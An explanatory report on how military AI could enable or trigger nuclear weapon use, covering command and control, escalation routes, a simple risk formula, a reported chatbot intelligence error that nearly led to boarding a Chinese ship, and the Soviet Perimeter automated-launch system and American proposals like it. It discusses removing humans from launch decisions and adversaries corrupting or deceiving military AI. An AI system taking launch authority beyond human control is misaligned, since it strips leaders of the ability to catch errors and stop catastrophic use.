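# Whether AI enables or triggers nuclear weapon use: misread signals, regional tensions and escalation

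## How a nuclear war could begin and where AI enters

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets and steer weapons, and all nuclear-armed states are investing in it. AI would be a trigger if it set off the use of a nuclear weapon, and an enabler if it made that use more likely once a crisis or some other cause was already present. Many analysts see AI as an enabler.

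Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, and about 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Russia and the United States own around 83 per cent of the warheads in these stockpiles. These estimates are less certain than they used to be, because New START, the last treaty under which the two countries declared their deployments, expired in February 2026.

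### Routes to nuclear use

A nuclear war would probably grow out of a conventional one. A conflict escalates when it grows in intensity or scope past a threshold that one side regards as critical. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a 2025 paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), sorts escalation into the usual three kinds.

Deliberate escalation occurs when a state chooses to escalate, for example by firing a nuclear weapon to halt an invader because its own army is collapsing. Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts on purpose but does not foresee the effect on its rival. An air force might bomb a missile base in a conventional campaign without knowing that some of its missiles are nuclear, and the rival might conclude that its whole arsenal is under attack. Accidental escalation results from a mistaken or unauthorised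 act, such as a crew firing without orders. A launch in response to a false alarm is also accidental, even though the leader means to order it, because the leader is responding to an attack that does not exist.

Whether a leader would be tempted to strike first depends a good deal on which forces would survive to retaliate. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Counterforce attacks, which target an enemy's military forces and above all its nuclear forces and their command, threaten that capability. Strategic stability means that no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, and it is easiest to maintain when each state trusts its own second-strike capability.

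According to Kristensen and Korda, one missile with several independently aimed warheads could destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos. A defender who expects such an attack therefore has an incentive to fire before it lands. For decades, Russia and the United States have cited the danger of losing missiles in their silos as their reason for keeping missiles on high alert.

### From the sensor to the launch order

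Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people and systems that warn of an attack, support leaders' decisions and transmit their orders. Governments define it differently. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that in China the term refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, while the US definition covers the infrastructure for planning, making decisions and directing forces. The US system is the best documented, so it is the main example here.

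The chain begins with detection, when satellites register the heat of a rocket motor and radars follow the object. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the US equipment as semi-automated, with software helping to detect and track a possible launch and human operators interpreting what it finds. This interpretation is the second step, assessment, in which the operators must decide whether the track is a missile, whether a faulty sensor produced it, and whether a real launch is an attack or something harmless such as a test. That last judgement needs political and military context, which a radar cannot supply.

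The next step is advice to the leader. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey of official and technical sources, lists the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and senior commanders as the US president's advisers. US Strategic Command and other commands prepare much of the advice before any crisis by choosing and vetting possible targets. The president then decides. The order goes to the forces through dedicated terminals and radios (transmission), and crews launch the weapons (execution). In China, the order would probably take a shorter path. Saalman cites an assessment that it would go straight from the Central Military Commission, the top military body, to the launch units, bypassing the joint command that runs conventional campaigns.

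How long all this may take depends partly on posture. Launch on warning allows a country to launch nuclear weapons on signs of an incoming attack, before it lands. US officials prefer the term "launch under attack" and stress that several independent sensors would have to confirm the warning. Su and colleagues consider that term misleading, since the US missiles would still leave before any enemy warhead had exploded. Kristensen and Korda estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

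The nine nuclear-armed states also differ in who may order the use of nuclear weapons and in whether they store warheads separately from missiles in peacetime. The table combines what SIPRI, Kristensen and Korda, and Su and colleagues report for five of them.

| State | Who may order nuclear use | Alert posture | Warheads in peacetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President alone | Launch on warning | Many on missiles at high alert |
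| Russia | President alone | Launch on warning, by outside descriptions | Many on missiles at high alert |
| France | President alone | No launch on warning | A smaller number at high alert |
| China | Possibly a collective body | Pledge not to use nuclear weapons first; US officials see a move towards launch on warning | Most in storage, perhaps up to 34 deployed |
| India | Political council of the Nuclear Command Authority | Pledge not to use nuclear weapons first; some analysts see a launch-on-warning capability in the making | Long in storage, perhaps a few now on one submarine |

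These arrangements affect how likely an error is to be caught before a launch. Where one person can authorise a launch, that person's misreading can be enough to cause one. A collective body adds people who might object, and SIPRI suggests that several layers of human authorisation could catch both technical failures and the biases that machine advice may introduce. Separate storage helps simply by slowing a launch.

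China and India may both be shortening the time they need to launch nuclear weapons. The US Department of Defense assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos, though it is unconfirmed whether any of them carry nuclear warheads. Yang Chengjun, a retired colonel of China's missile force, wrote in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons land, reacting "within a few minutes". India has begun to place missiles in sealed canisters, which allow crews to fit the warheads in advance.

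### Three places where AI enters

AI can be used in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), in the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons, or in military systems that have no nuclear role but affect the crisis in which a leader decides whether to use those weapons. Most of the AI at issue is machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

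The most concrete public example of AI in NC3 is in detection. In 2024 the US defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. According to Agahi, the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. AI could also detect odd patterns in sensor readings that reveal a broken sensor before anyone acts on its alarm. Su and colleagues identify targeting and decision support as the other parts of NC3 where states use AI or might use it.

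The usual example of AI in a delivery vehicle is Poseidon, Russia's uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle. It will reportedly operate autonomously once Russia deploys it, a concern related to the separate problem of machines that could start a nuclear attack themselves. More ordinary uses get less attention, such as precision guidance in China's DF-26, a missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. Saalman lists this guidance among the functions that AI is thought to improve.

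Military use of AI is most advanced outside nuclear operations. During the 2026 war against Iran, US forces used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, and Agahi writes that this greatly shortened the time needed for targeting. Iran has no nuclear weapons, but in a war against a nuclear-armed enemy, the same tools would set the pace of the fighting and influence what each government believed about the other. They might also help find and hit targets important to the enemy's nuclear forces, because states often run conventional and nuclear operations through the same satellites, bases and command systems.

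Many of these tools are decision-support systems, software that gathers data into a picture of a situation, predicts events or recommends actions to a human who decides. How well a system predicts depends on the subject. The impact point of a ballistic missile follows from physics, but a rival government's resolve has to be guessed from its conduct, and SIPRI expects AI to be much weaker at judging resolve. Systems that recommend actions go furthest, and *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one built for use outside the nuclear forces.

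Machine learning brings weaknesses to each of these jobs. It is brittle, meaning it can work well on cases like those in its training data but fail badly on unfamiliar ones. This is a problem for nuclear crises, which have been too few to provide much training data. It is also opaque. Users, and often developers, cannot trace how the system reached its answer, which makes a wrong answer hard to challenge quickly. An enemy can also corrupt the training data or feed the system misleading inputs. People who accept the output without enough checking, a habit known as automation bias, pass on any of these errors.

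### What is known about adoption in 2026

Governments keep NC3 secret, and published accounts disagree about how much AI it uses. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI now contributes to the development and operation of many NC3 systems. They assume that it is used mainly for support work, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance, running training simulators and routinely monitoring the forces, and that it is not used for launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) gives a similar account of the Pentagon, where nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though work on AI to protect NC3 against cyberattack continues.

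In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, written for the Arms Control Association, Kimball (2026) says the US, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI tools into their nuclear command systems as well as their conventional ones. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in September 2026, lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support among the uses AI is already moving into.

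Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the nuclear system. NTI includes the whole nuclear enterprise and whatever supports it, so a program that searches satellite images for a conventional headquarters matters if its output could reach the people who assess a nuclear warning. Kristensen and Korda mean only nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Kimball names no AI system fielded in NC3, and proponents of the more reassuring view call it an assumption. There is good public evidence of AI around the nuclear forces, but little of AI in the steps between a warning and a launch order. Given the secrecy, that is only weak evidence that AI is absent from those steps.

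Saalman's survey shows that public information about AI in nuclear forces varies by country. US documents give the most detail. They include a strategy for using machine learning to design, manufacture and monitor the stockpile, released in 2024 by the agency that maintains US warheads. For China, most of the detail comes from technical journals, media and industry reports, which point to AI in radars, early-warning platforms and bombers. Indian sources suggest that AI plays a part in producing nuclear-capable missiles, but a 2022 defence ministry report on military AI does not contain the word "nuclear", and Indian envoys to the United Nations refused to discuss the subject with Saalman. No published source establishes whether any leader's nuclear briefing already includes an assessment made by AI.

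In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request to companies with a deadline of 24 September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asks for AI that merges radar, satellite and intelligence data into a constantly updated picture of space and missile threats. New data should reach the display within five seconds, ideally within two. The software should attach confidence scores to its alerts, show its reasoning, and send its output directly to automated command systems as well as to human operators. The request is evidence of demand, but the product may never enter service.

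Governments' public statements mostly concern the decision to use nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States committed themselves in 2022 to human control over nuclear use, and the US and Chinese presidents jointly affirmed the same principle in November 2024. Pakistan endorsed a similar international declaration that year. Su and colleagues found no clear official position from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea. In a November 2025 white paper, China returned to looser wording, human control over "relevant weapon systems", and the United States published no new review of its nuclear posture that year. The 2022 commitment also covers actions "critical to informing" a decision on nuclear use, which could include detection, assessment and advice, but the three governments have not specified which actions those are.

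## What it means to call AI an enabler and not a trigger

Governments have pledged human control in response to the fear that a machine might start a nuclear war, but many analysts worry more about how AI will change what people do. Edward Geist, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, expressed an early version of this view when he said that autonomous systems could make catastrophic war more likely without killing anyone (quoted in World Economic Forum, 2018). For example, surveillance might become so thorough that an adversary fears losing its ability to retaliate and takes risks to restore it.

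### Triggers, enablers and other causes

A trigger directly sets off nuclear use, while an enabler only makes it more likely. Two other terms are easy to confuse with these. A root cause is the underlying reason two states might fight at all, and a necessary condition is something the outcome could not happen without.

The outbreak of the First World War involved all four. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914 was the trigger, and the rivalries among the European powers were the root cause. Many leaders also believed that railways and fast-firing artillery gave the attacker a decisive advantage. This belief was an enabler, because it made governments hurry. Mass armies were a necessary condition for a war on that scale, but they had existed for decades without such a war.

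An enabler can make an outcome more likely without being necessary for it. Alcohol makes car crashes more frequent, although sober drivers crash too. Similarly, AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even if most of the ways such a war might begin did not involve AI.

To test AI's role in a particular case, one can ask whether nuclear weapons would still have been used without the AI but with everything else unchanged, and then whether they would have been used with the AI but without the rivalry. If they would have been used without the AI, the AI made no difference. If they would have been used without the rivalry, the AI could have caused a disaster even between friendly countries, as when a faulty machine fires missiles at one. If both the AI and the rivalry were necessary, the AI contributed, but the test does not settle whether it was a trigger or an enabler. That also depends on what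 directly set off the launch. The assassination of 1914 was a trigger, even though it would not have led to a general war among friendly powers.

Applying the test fairly means judging whether the older method would have produced the same mistake, because an intelligence analyst without a chatbot still writes reports, and some of them are wrong. That judgment relies on imagination, since nobody can rerun a crisis and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

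Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* examines three past crises, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and concludes that AI in place of the humans might have chosen nuclear war in all three. This is an argument against letting a machine make the decision, but it is a poor guide to what happens when a machine only informs the person who decides.

### The claim as a formula

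A simple formula makes the enabler claim more precise:

Yearly chance of nuclear use = C × E × U + T

C is the chance of a serious crisis between nuclear-armed rivals in a given year. E is the chance that such a crisis grows into fighting that threatens one side's survival or its nuclear forces. U is the chance that someone then uses a nuclear weapon. T is the chance that AI leads to nuclear use when there is no crisis. According to the enabler claim, T is close to zero and AI increases the risk of nuclear use by raising E and U.

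Nobody knows the real values, so these numbers are invented. If C is 0.2, E is 0.1, U is 0.05 and T is zero, the yearly chance of nuclear use is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. If AI raises both E and U by half, the chance more than doubles to 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.075 = 0.00225. Over fifty years at a constant rate, the total risk would rise from about 5 per cent to about 11 per cent. If better relations between the rivals also halve C, the yearly chance falls to 0.001125, close to its original value, even though the AI is still in use.

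Because C, E and U are multiplied together, the risk AI adds depends on how often the rivals get into crises. In the example, AI adds 0.00125 to the yearly chance of nuclear use when C is 0.2. If C were 0.02, the same AI would add a tenth as much. T is added separately, so it remains however rare crises become.

The most important complication is that AI may also raise C, for instance through an arms race or through disinformation that stirs up a dispute. If it raised C by half along with E and U, the yearly chance in the example would be 0.003375, more than three times the original figure. AI would then be making the rivalry worse, so the two would no longer be separate problems. AI could also lower C, if leaders came to see crises as so dangerous that they avoided them.

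A machine might also launch a weapon in the middle of a crisis. The formula counts that launch under U, even though the machine would clearly be the trigger. The enabler claim therefore requires both that T is near zero and that, during a crisis, AI affects nuclear use through decisions that people make.

### Why Singer expects people to decide

The military strategist P. W. Singer defends the view that AI is an enabler and not a trigger in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026). He was responding partly to a King's College London study in which language models often chose nuclear weapons in simulated crises. He thinks such studies put AI in a role that no government would give it.

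The first premise is that no government will delegate the launch decision to AI. One reason is technical, as the AI would have to withstand an enemy's attempts to manipulate its inputs, which has proved very hard, and there is no training data from nuclear wars. There are also laws and agreements against it. But technology improves and governments can change or ignore laws, so Singer relies mostly on politics. Elected leaders would risk their careers by proposing this in a country where only 3 per cent of people would trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, Singer writes, launch authority belongs solely to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, although SIPRI's researchers think a collective body may have to approve.

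Cold War history gives reason to doubt this premise. War on the Rocks notes that Moscow deployed a semi-autonomous launch system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, during that period, and suggests that a country like Russia could automate nuclear use again. Singer's political argument does not fully answer this, because a leader who fears dying in a surprise attack could arrange for automatic retaliation without giving up any power while alive. Common Dreams' *No World Leader Wants to Push the Nuclear Button* (2026) suggests, more speculatively, that leaders might welcome a machine's decision because it would spare them the judgement of history. That is conceivable, but leaders could also avoid blame by not launching.

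Singer's second premise is that leaders will not follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. People who rise to the top of a government are usually self-confident. Singer doubts that a president would let AI choose a Supreme Court nominee, let alone a nuclear target.

This may well be true of presidents, but is less clearly true of the people who inform them. In September 2026 CNN reported that US forces had come close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier that year. According to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model, an AI system trained on text, to produce a report saying the ship carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that officials called off the operation after finding that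 the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Military aircraft were already in the air by then. CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war".

Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the episode looks like a textbook example of automation bias. That diagnosis is uncertain because it is not known exactly how the analyst used the chatbot. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers existed long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder to see where their data came from.

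Some senior officers may want a machine to give them answers. Futurism quotes Schneider as having heard combatant commanders, who run the main US military commands, ask for such help in a crisis, based on war game results. A president could unknowingly act on a machine's error that had already passed through several human briefings, though none of this shows that a president would obey a chatbot.

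The third premise is that armed forces want AI for other tasks. More than 90 per cent of military jobs are in support roles such as logistics and medicine, where military uses of AI have obvious civilian parallels. In combat, AI is most useful for finding, striking and rechecking moving targets. US forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war against Iran. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, are meant for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

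That last piece of evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a government would be unlikely to advertise its most secret nuclear projects. Not all nuclear targets are large and fixed, either. AI is supposed to help find moving targets such as mobile missile launchers. A tool bought for conventional war may also end up being used for nuclear purposes. Hirsh (2025) reports in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* that experts find it increasingly hard to separate nuclear decisions about targeting and escalation from conventional ones. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Hirsh that the Pentagon appeared to have no standing guidance on whether and how AI should enter nuclear command and control.

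If all three premises hold, people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The objections do not overturn this conclusion, except perhaps for automated retaliation. But they do show that leaving the decision to people provides less safety than it might seem to, because a person can base the final decision on information that machines have largely assembled.

### Three ways AI could make people more likely to choose war

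Singer does not find the conclusion reassuring either, arguing that arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed make people more likely to choose war.

Arms racing comes first. It is a form of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival feel less safe and respond in kind. Singer thinks AI makes the problem worse than earlier weapons did, because policymakers seem to regard second place in AI as total defeat. With earlier weapons, a country could fall behind and still be a threat. Between 1908 and 1912 Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29, about 59 per cent as many, and its fleet still worried the British throughout the First World War. Today China deters the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, or 16 per cent.

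They also fear that a rival who gets ahead might stay ahead forever, because a sufficiently advanced AI could keep widening the lead. Singer does not claim that this will happen, but the fear is enough to make every technical milestone look like a possible catastrophe, as when American commentators called the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 a "Sputnik moment". And since nobody knows the best military use of AI, governments cannot be sure that they are competing to develop the right capabilities.

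An old objection to this kind of argument is that arms races are more a symptom of hostility than a cause. Without AI, the United States and China would still compete over Taiwan, trade and missiles. Singer's own figures also suggest that a state can be far behind in weapons and remain safe, as long as it can retaliate. An AI gap would be much more dangerous if it threatened that ability, or if leaders wrongly believed that it did. So the arms race probably raises C somewhat, but it is hard to say how much it adds to the existing rivalry.

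Singer's second mechanism, miscalculation, has several sources. Chinese war games have practised deceiving an enemy's AI. AI-generated images have already misled heads of state, and US and Pakistani leaders have reacted to such images or spread them. Militaries can also count each other's ships and estimate the size of each other's data centres, but they cannot easily tell how well a rival's AI model will perform in battle. During the Cold War, Americans wrongly believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, even though bombers and missiles are much easier to measure than AI capabilities.

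AI can also correct mistakes. It might expose a fake image, or notice that a supposed mobilisation is a routine exercise. The enabler claim holds only if, at least in a crisis, the errors AI introduces outweigh those it prevents. Singer gives good reasons to expect new errors but no way to compare them with the prevented ones.

The third mechanism is speed. Singer's main example is the boost-glide weapon, which rises on a rocket, then glides and manoeuvres towards its target. AI-enabled navigation and control help it evade sensors and defences, so the defender detects it later. Singer estimates that leaders would have less than ten minutes to decide, instead of the traditional 15 to 30. Hurried leaders tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis, US officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the early days and had time to reject them.

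This example is weaker on the first part of the counterfactual test. The US Pershing II missile had a manoeuvring, radar-guided warhead in 1983, long before modern machine learning. Satellites can still detect the heat of the rocket that launches a boost-glide weapon, so a country with such satellites would mostly lose certainty about the target rather than warning of the launch. AI may improve these weapons, but much of the time pressure would exist without it.

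### New risks or old ones made worse

In its 2025 paper, SIPRI takes up the more open question of whether AI introduces new nuclear risks, worsens existing ones, or changes the nature of escalation itself. In the formula, worsening an existing risk means raising C, E or U, while a new risk might make T large enough to matter. If AI changed the nature of escalation, the formula would be a bad description of it. For example, fighting might move so fast that the crisis, the threat to nuclear forces and the decision to launch became practically a single event.

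Most of the dangers in the SIPRI paper are old ones that AI could make worse. Conventional and nuclear forces shared satellites and bases before AI, and soldiers trusted automated systems too much before machine learning. Other dangers look newer. The phrasing of a language model's answer, or the design of its screen, could influence a leader's choice even if the system recommended nothing, and because such models are opaque, that influence would be hard to trace. SIPRI's overall judgement, which is close to Singer's, is that AI will affect escalation less by removing people from decisions than by undermining the conditions they need to exercise judgement.

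SIPRI returned to the question at a workshop in Stockholm on 22 and 23 September 2025. Diplomats and experts, including some from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, worked through three scenarios and discussed whether military AI creates new escalation risks or worsens old ones. SIPRI announced no findings but said the discussions would contribute to a later publication.

*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, gives a different answer. It argues that AI's most important effect will be to help people think differently about escalation, risk and bargaining. This fits SIPRI's third possibility better than the other two. The change could make nuclear use more or less likely. For example, a leader who understood an enemy's fears better might be less likely to use nuclear weapons.

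### Slovic and Lin on amplified human error

Some warnings that AI could trigger a nuclear war describe the same thing Singer does. One example is *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin (2026). They argue that ordinary human fallibility, "amplified by machines", may be enough for catastrophe. The AI does not have to launch a weapon or even recommend a strike, so it is an enabler by this section's definitions.

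Slovic and Lin's main concern is psychic numbing, the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. They describe a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a hypothetical ground war with Iran that the United States could win. A nuclear strike on a major city would end the war sooner and prevent further American troop deaths. Among participants who read that the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, 31.6 per cent preferred it to continuing the ground war, compared with 27.6 per cent of those who read that it would kill 2 million.

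Later in the study, the participants saw both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1 per cent, but combined support for the two nuclear options rose to 40 per cent because the smaller strike looked moderate next to the worse one.

This experiment did not involve AI, and the participants were members of the public, not leaders with advisers, so it cannot show that AI makes nuclear use more likely. It does show that accurate information is not enough to prevent bad judgement, and that the list of options matters. A decision-support system that quickly produced several nuclear options might have a similar effect, even if every casualty estimate were correct. Slovic and Lin also imagine a military exercise in which AI correctly detects missile launchers on the move and a worried official suspects the worst. Better sensors would not remove the danger in that case.

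The experiment also shows that the formula leaves out cases where a leader uses nuclear weapons to save soldiers' lives or end a war early. In the scenario, the United States was winning, and its survival and nuclear forces were not in danger, so the fighting would not count under E. AI could be an enabler in such cases too, even without a nuclear-armed rival.

### Where the disagreement is real

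Singer writes that AI will not start a nuclear war, while Slovic and Lin write that it could. They differ mostly in wording, since in both accounts a person gives the order and AI makes that order more likely. "Start" and "trigger" cover the whole chain of events for Slovic and Lin, but only the final decision for Singer.

People disagree about automation. Anyone who thinks that Russia or another state might let a machine launch a retaliatory strike must give T, or the machine's share of U, a higher value than Singer does. Better political relations would not fully remove that danger.

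Writers also disagree about how much protection a human provides. In Singer's account, a leader's self-confidence guards against a launch on a machine's advice, because leaders reject bad advice when they recognise it as a machine's. Keating, and Slovic and Lin, argue that machine outputs can distort human judgement, and that leaders may never notice the influence.

The lack of training data has led to two different predictions. Singer sees it as a reason governments will not trust AI with nuclear decisions. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) warns that a system trained on other kinds of crisis would be more likely to miss or misinterpret signals in a nuclear one. Both can be right if governments use AI to interpret the crisis but keep it away from the launch order.

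Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees possible benefits in using AI for predictive maintenance and operational planning, but also significant risks, some of them inherent in machine learning. Predictive maintenance, such as forecasting when a missile part will fail, is not a trigger for nuclear use and in most circumstances is not an enabler either.

Public warnings are a poor measure of expert opinion. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports that an assembly of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders at the Vatican warned that humans are rapidly losing control over existential decisions. The Bulletin cited AI in nuclear decision-making among its reasons for setting its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026. These statements show that prominent people are worried, but neither is a survey, and neither distinguishes the fear that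 a machine will launch nuclear weapons from the fear that it will mislead a person into doing so.

### Three difficult cases

Suppose an AI warning system reports incoming missiles when there are none, and a leader orders retaliation. Strictly speaking, the leader's decision is the trigger. But the false alarm was the leader's only reason to fire, so calling the AI a mere enabler seems to understate its role. There would have been no launch without the AI's mistake, unless an older system had made the same one. If the two countries had not been rivals, though, the leader would probably have assumed the system was faulty, as a US president would if a computer reported a British attack.

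The effect of the false alarm also depends on its timing: it raises U during a war, when the leader already expects an attack, but counts toward T if it leads to nuclear use when there is no crisis. Human control over the launch is therefore not enough to bring T close to zero. Someone must also catch the false alarm, and Singer's premises do not guarantee that.

In the second case, an autonomous drone in a conventional war strikes a nuclear base that nobody told it to attack. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood* includes incidents of this kind, in which an autonomous weapon without a nuclear warhead sets off an escalation that ends in nuclear war. The drone has triggered an accidental escalation, since no person chose the target, but it has not triggered nuclear use, because the other side's leaders still have to decide how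 to respond. They may believe that the attack was deliberate and that they are about to lose more of their arsenal. Between friendly states, the same malfunction would lead to an apology and an investigation. The drone has raised E, and it is an enabler of any nuclear use that follows.

The third case begins with a fake video of a massacre on a disputed border. One government believes it and mobilises its army, and its nuclear-armed rival mobilises in response. The video triggered the crisis, so AI raised C. Several more decisions would have to go wrong before anyone used a nuclear weapon, so AI would again be an enabler of nuclear use. A person made the video, and a forger without AI might have managed something similar. In July 1870 the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck published an edited telegram that made a diplomatic exchange look like an insult to France, and France declared war within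 a week. AI makes convincing forgeries cheaper and quicker to produce. But mobilising an army usually takes days, so a government would have more time to check a video than a missile warning.

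## Automated launch, the case in which a machine would be the trigger

Singer's view that AI is only an enabler holds only if no government lets a machine launch nuclear weapons. As far as outsiders know, the Soviet Union came closest to doing so. In the mid-1980s it began operating Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation even if an American attack killed the leaders in Moscow.

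### How Perimeter worked

Much of what the public knows about Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build it and spoke to Thompson (2009) for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*. The system was mostly dormant in peacetime. In a crisis, a high official could switch it on, and it would then monitor seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.

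If the sensors registered an explosion, Perimeter checked whether its links to the war room of the General Staff, the top military command, still worked. If they did, and no further signs of attack appeared during a waiting period that Gizmodo puts at between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shut down on the assumption that someone who could order retaliation was still alive. If the links had failed, launch authority passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, possibly a junior officer.

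The launch order would then travel by rocket. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed a test of 13 November 1984 from interviews with the system's designers and with US officials. The Soviets fired two missiles 40 minutes apart. The first, a communications rocket, flew within radio range of missile silos in Kazakhstan and relayed a launch order. The second, a long-range missile, received the order and flew to a test area in Kamchatka. In a war, such rockets would have crossed all the Soviet missile fields, transmitting for about 30 minutes, and the missiles below could have fired without any action by their crews.

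The two accounts differ on how much the people in the bunker had to decide. In Yarynich's version, the machine determined who would decide, and that person could refuse. In Blair's, a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" while the equipment composed the launch order. Both writers relied on people who had worked on the system, so the difference is hard to resolve. Even in Yarynich's version, the officer would have had a checklist and years of training in following checklists. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would have done alone in the bunker, Yarynich replied that he could not say.

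Perimeter was only partly automatic. A person had to switch it on and, according to Yarynich, another person had to order the launch. The machine handled the steps in between and then delivered the order.

Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, another of Thompson's sources, said that one purpose of Perimeter was to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who received an uncertain warning would otherwise have a few minutes to choose between launching and perhaps losing the chance to retaliate. Perimeter let the leader switch it on and wait instead. If the warning was false, no weapon would explode and the system would not launch any missiles. This kind of automation could make nuclear war less likely, as long as the leader trusted it and the sensors worked. Blair thought that nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that it clearly rose in a crisis, which is when a leader would turn the system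 on.

Moscow kept Perimeter top secret for years, which fits this explanation, because a machine meant to frighten the Americans would have worked only if they knew about it.

### Perimeter's present state

Russia appears to have kept the system. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, reports that Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed in a 2011 newspaper interview that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a retired general and former chief of staff of the same forces, said that Russia had modernised it, according to an Interfax report translated in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*. How it works today is unknown, though Ryabikhin mentions an unconfirmed claim that its central component uses AI software.

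The original system followed fixed if-then rules and did not need machine learning. The danger of automated launch therefore predates modern AI, and banning machine learning from nuclear command would not remove it. Machine learning would add further risks, because it can fail on unfamiliar inputs and its outputs are hard to explain.

Some evidence suggests that Russia wants to keep people in charge. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* finds that Russian reforms use AI to improve commanders' understanding of a situation and leave formal authority with them. Soviet designers, however, planned to have an operator assess images from the early-warning satellites alongside the automatic channel, but Ryabikhin writes that they later dropped the operator's part. They argued that experts had written and tested the algorithm, whereas an operator had less training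 and could be affected by emotion. Singer's argument that leaders will want to keep power for themselves does not cover engineers and generals who think a machine is more reliable.

### The argument over an American Dead Hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) propose going further than the Soviet Union did. They argue that new weapons leave the president too little time to respond. Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States, but a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch, and stealthy cruise missiles might arrive with hardly any warning. If an enemy believed it could destroy the US command system before the president responded, the threat of retaliation would no longer deter it.

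They consider three other remedies. The United States could build forces that can better survive a first strike, but it would have to accept many deaths and perhaps the loss of its leaders before responding. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent. Or it could place missiles close to its rivals, so that they too would have little time to react and might agree to arms control. They argue that AI deserves serious consideration compared with these options. The president would decide in advance how to respond to various attacks, and the system would detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces.

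Perimeter waited for a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact with the leadership, whereas the proposed American system might respond to missiles still in flight, when the attack could turn out to be a false alarm. The American system would also choose the response itself. Lowther and McGiffin say their main concern is the shrinking decision time, whichever remedy the country picks. They returned to the proposal in March 2024 with *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks.

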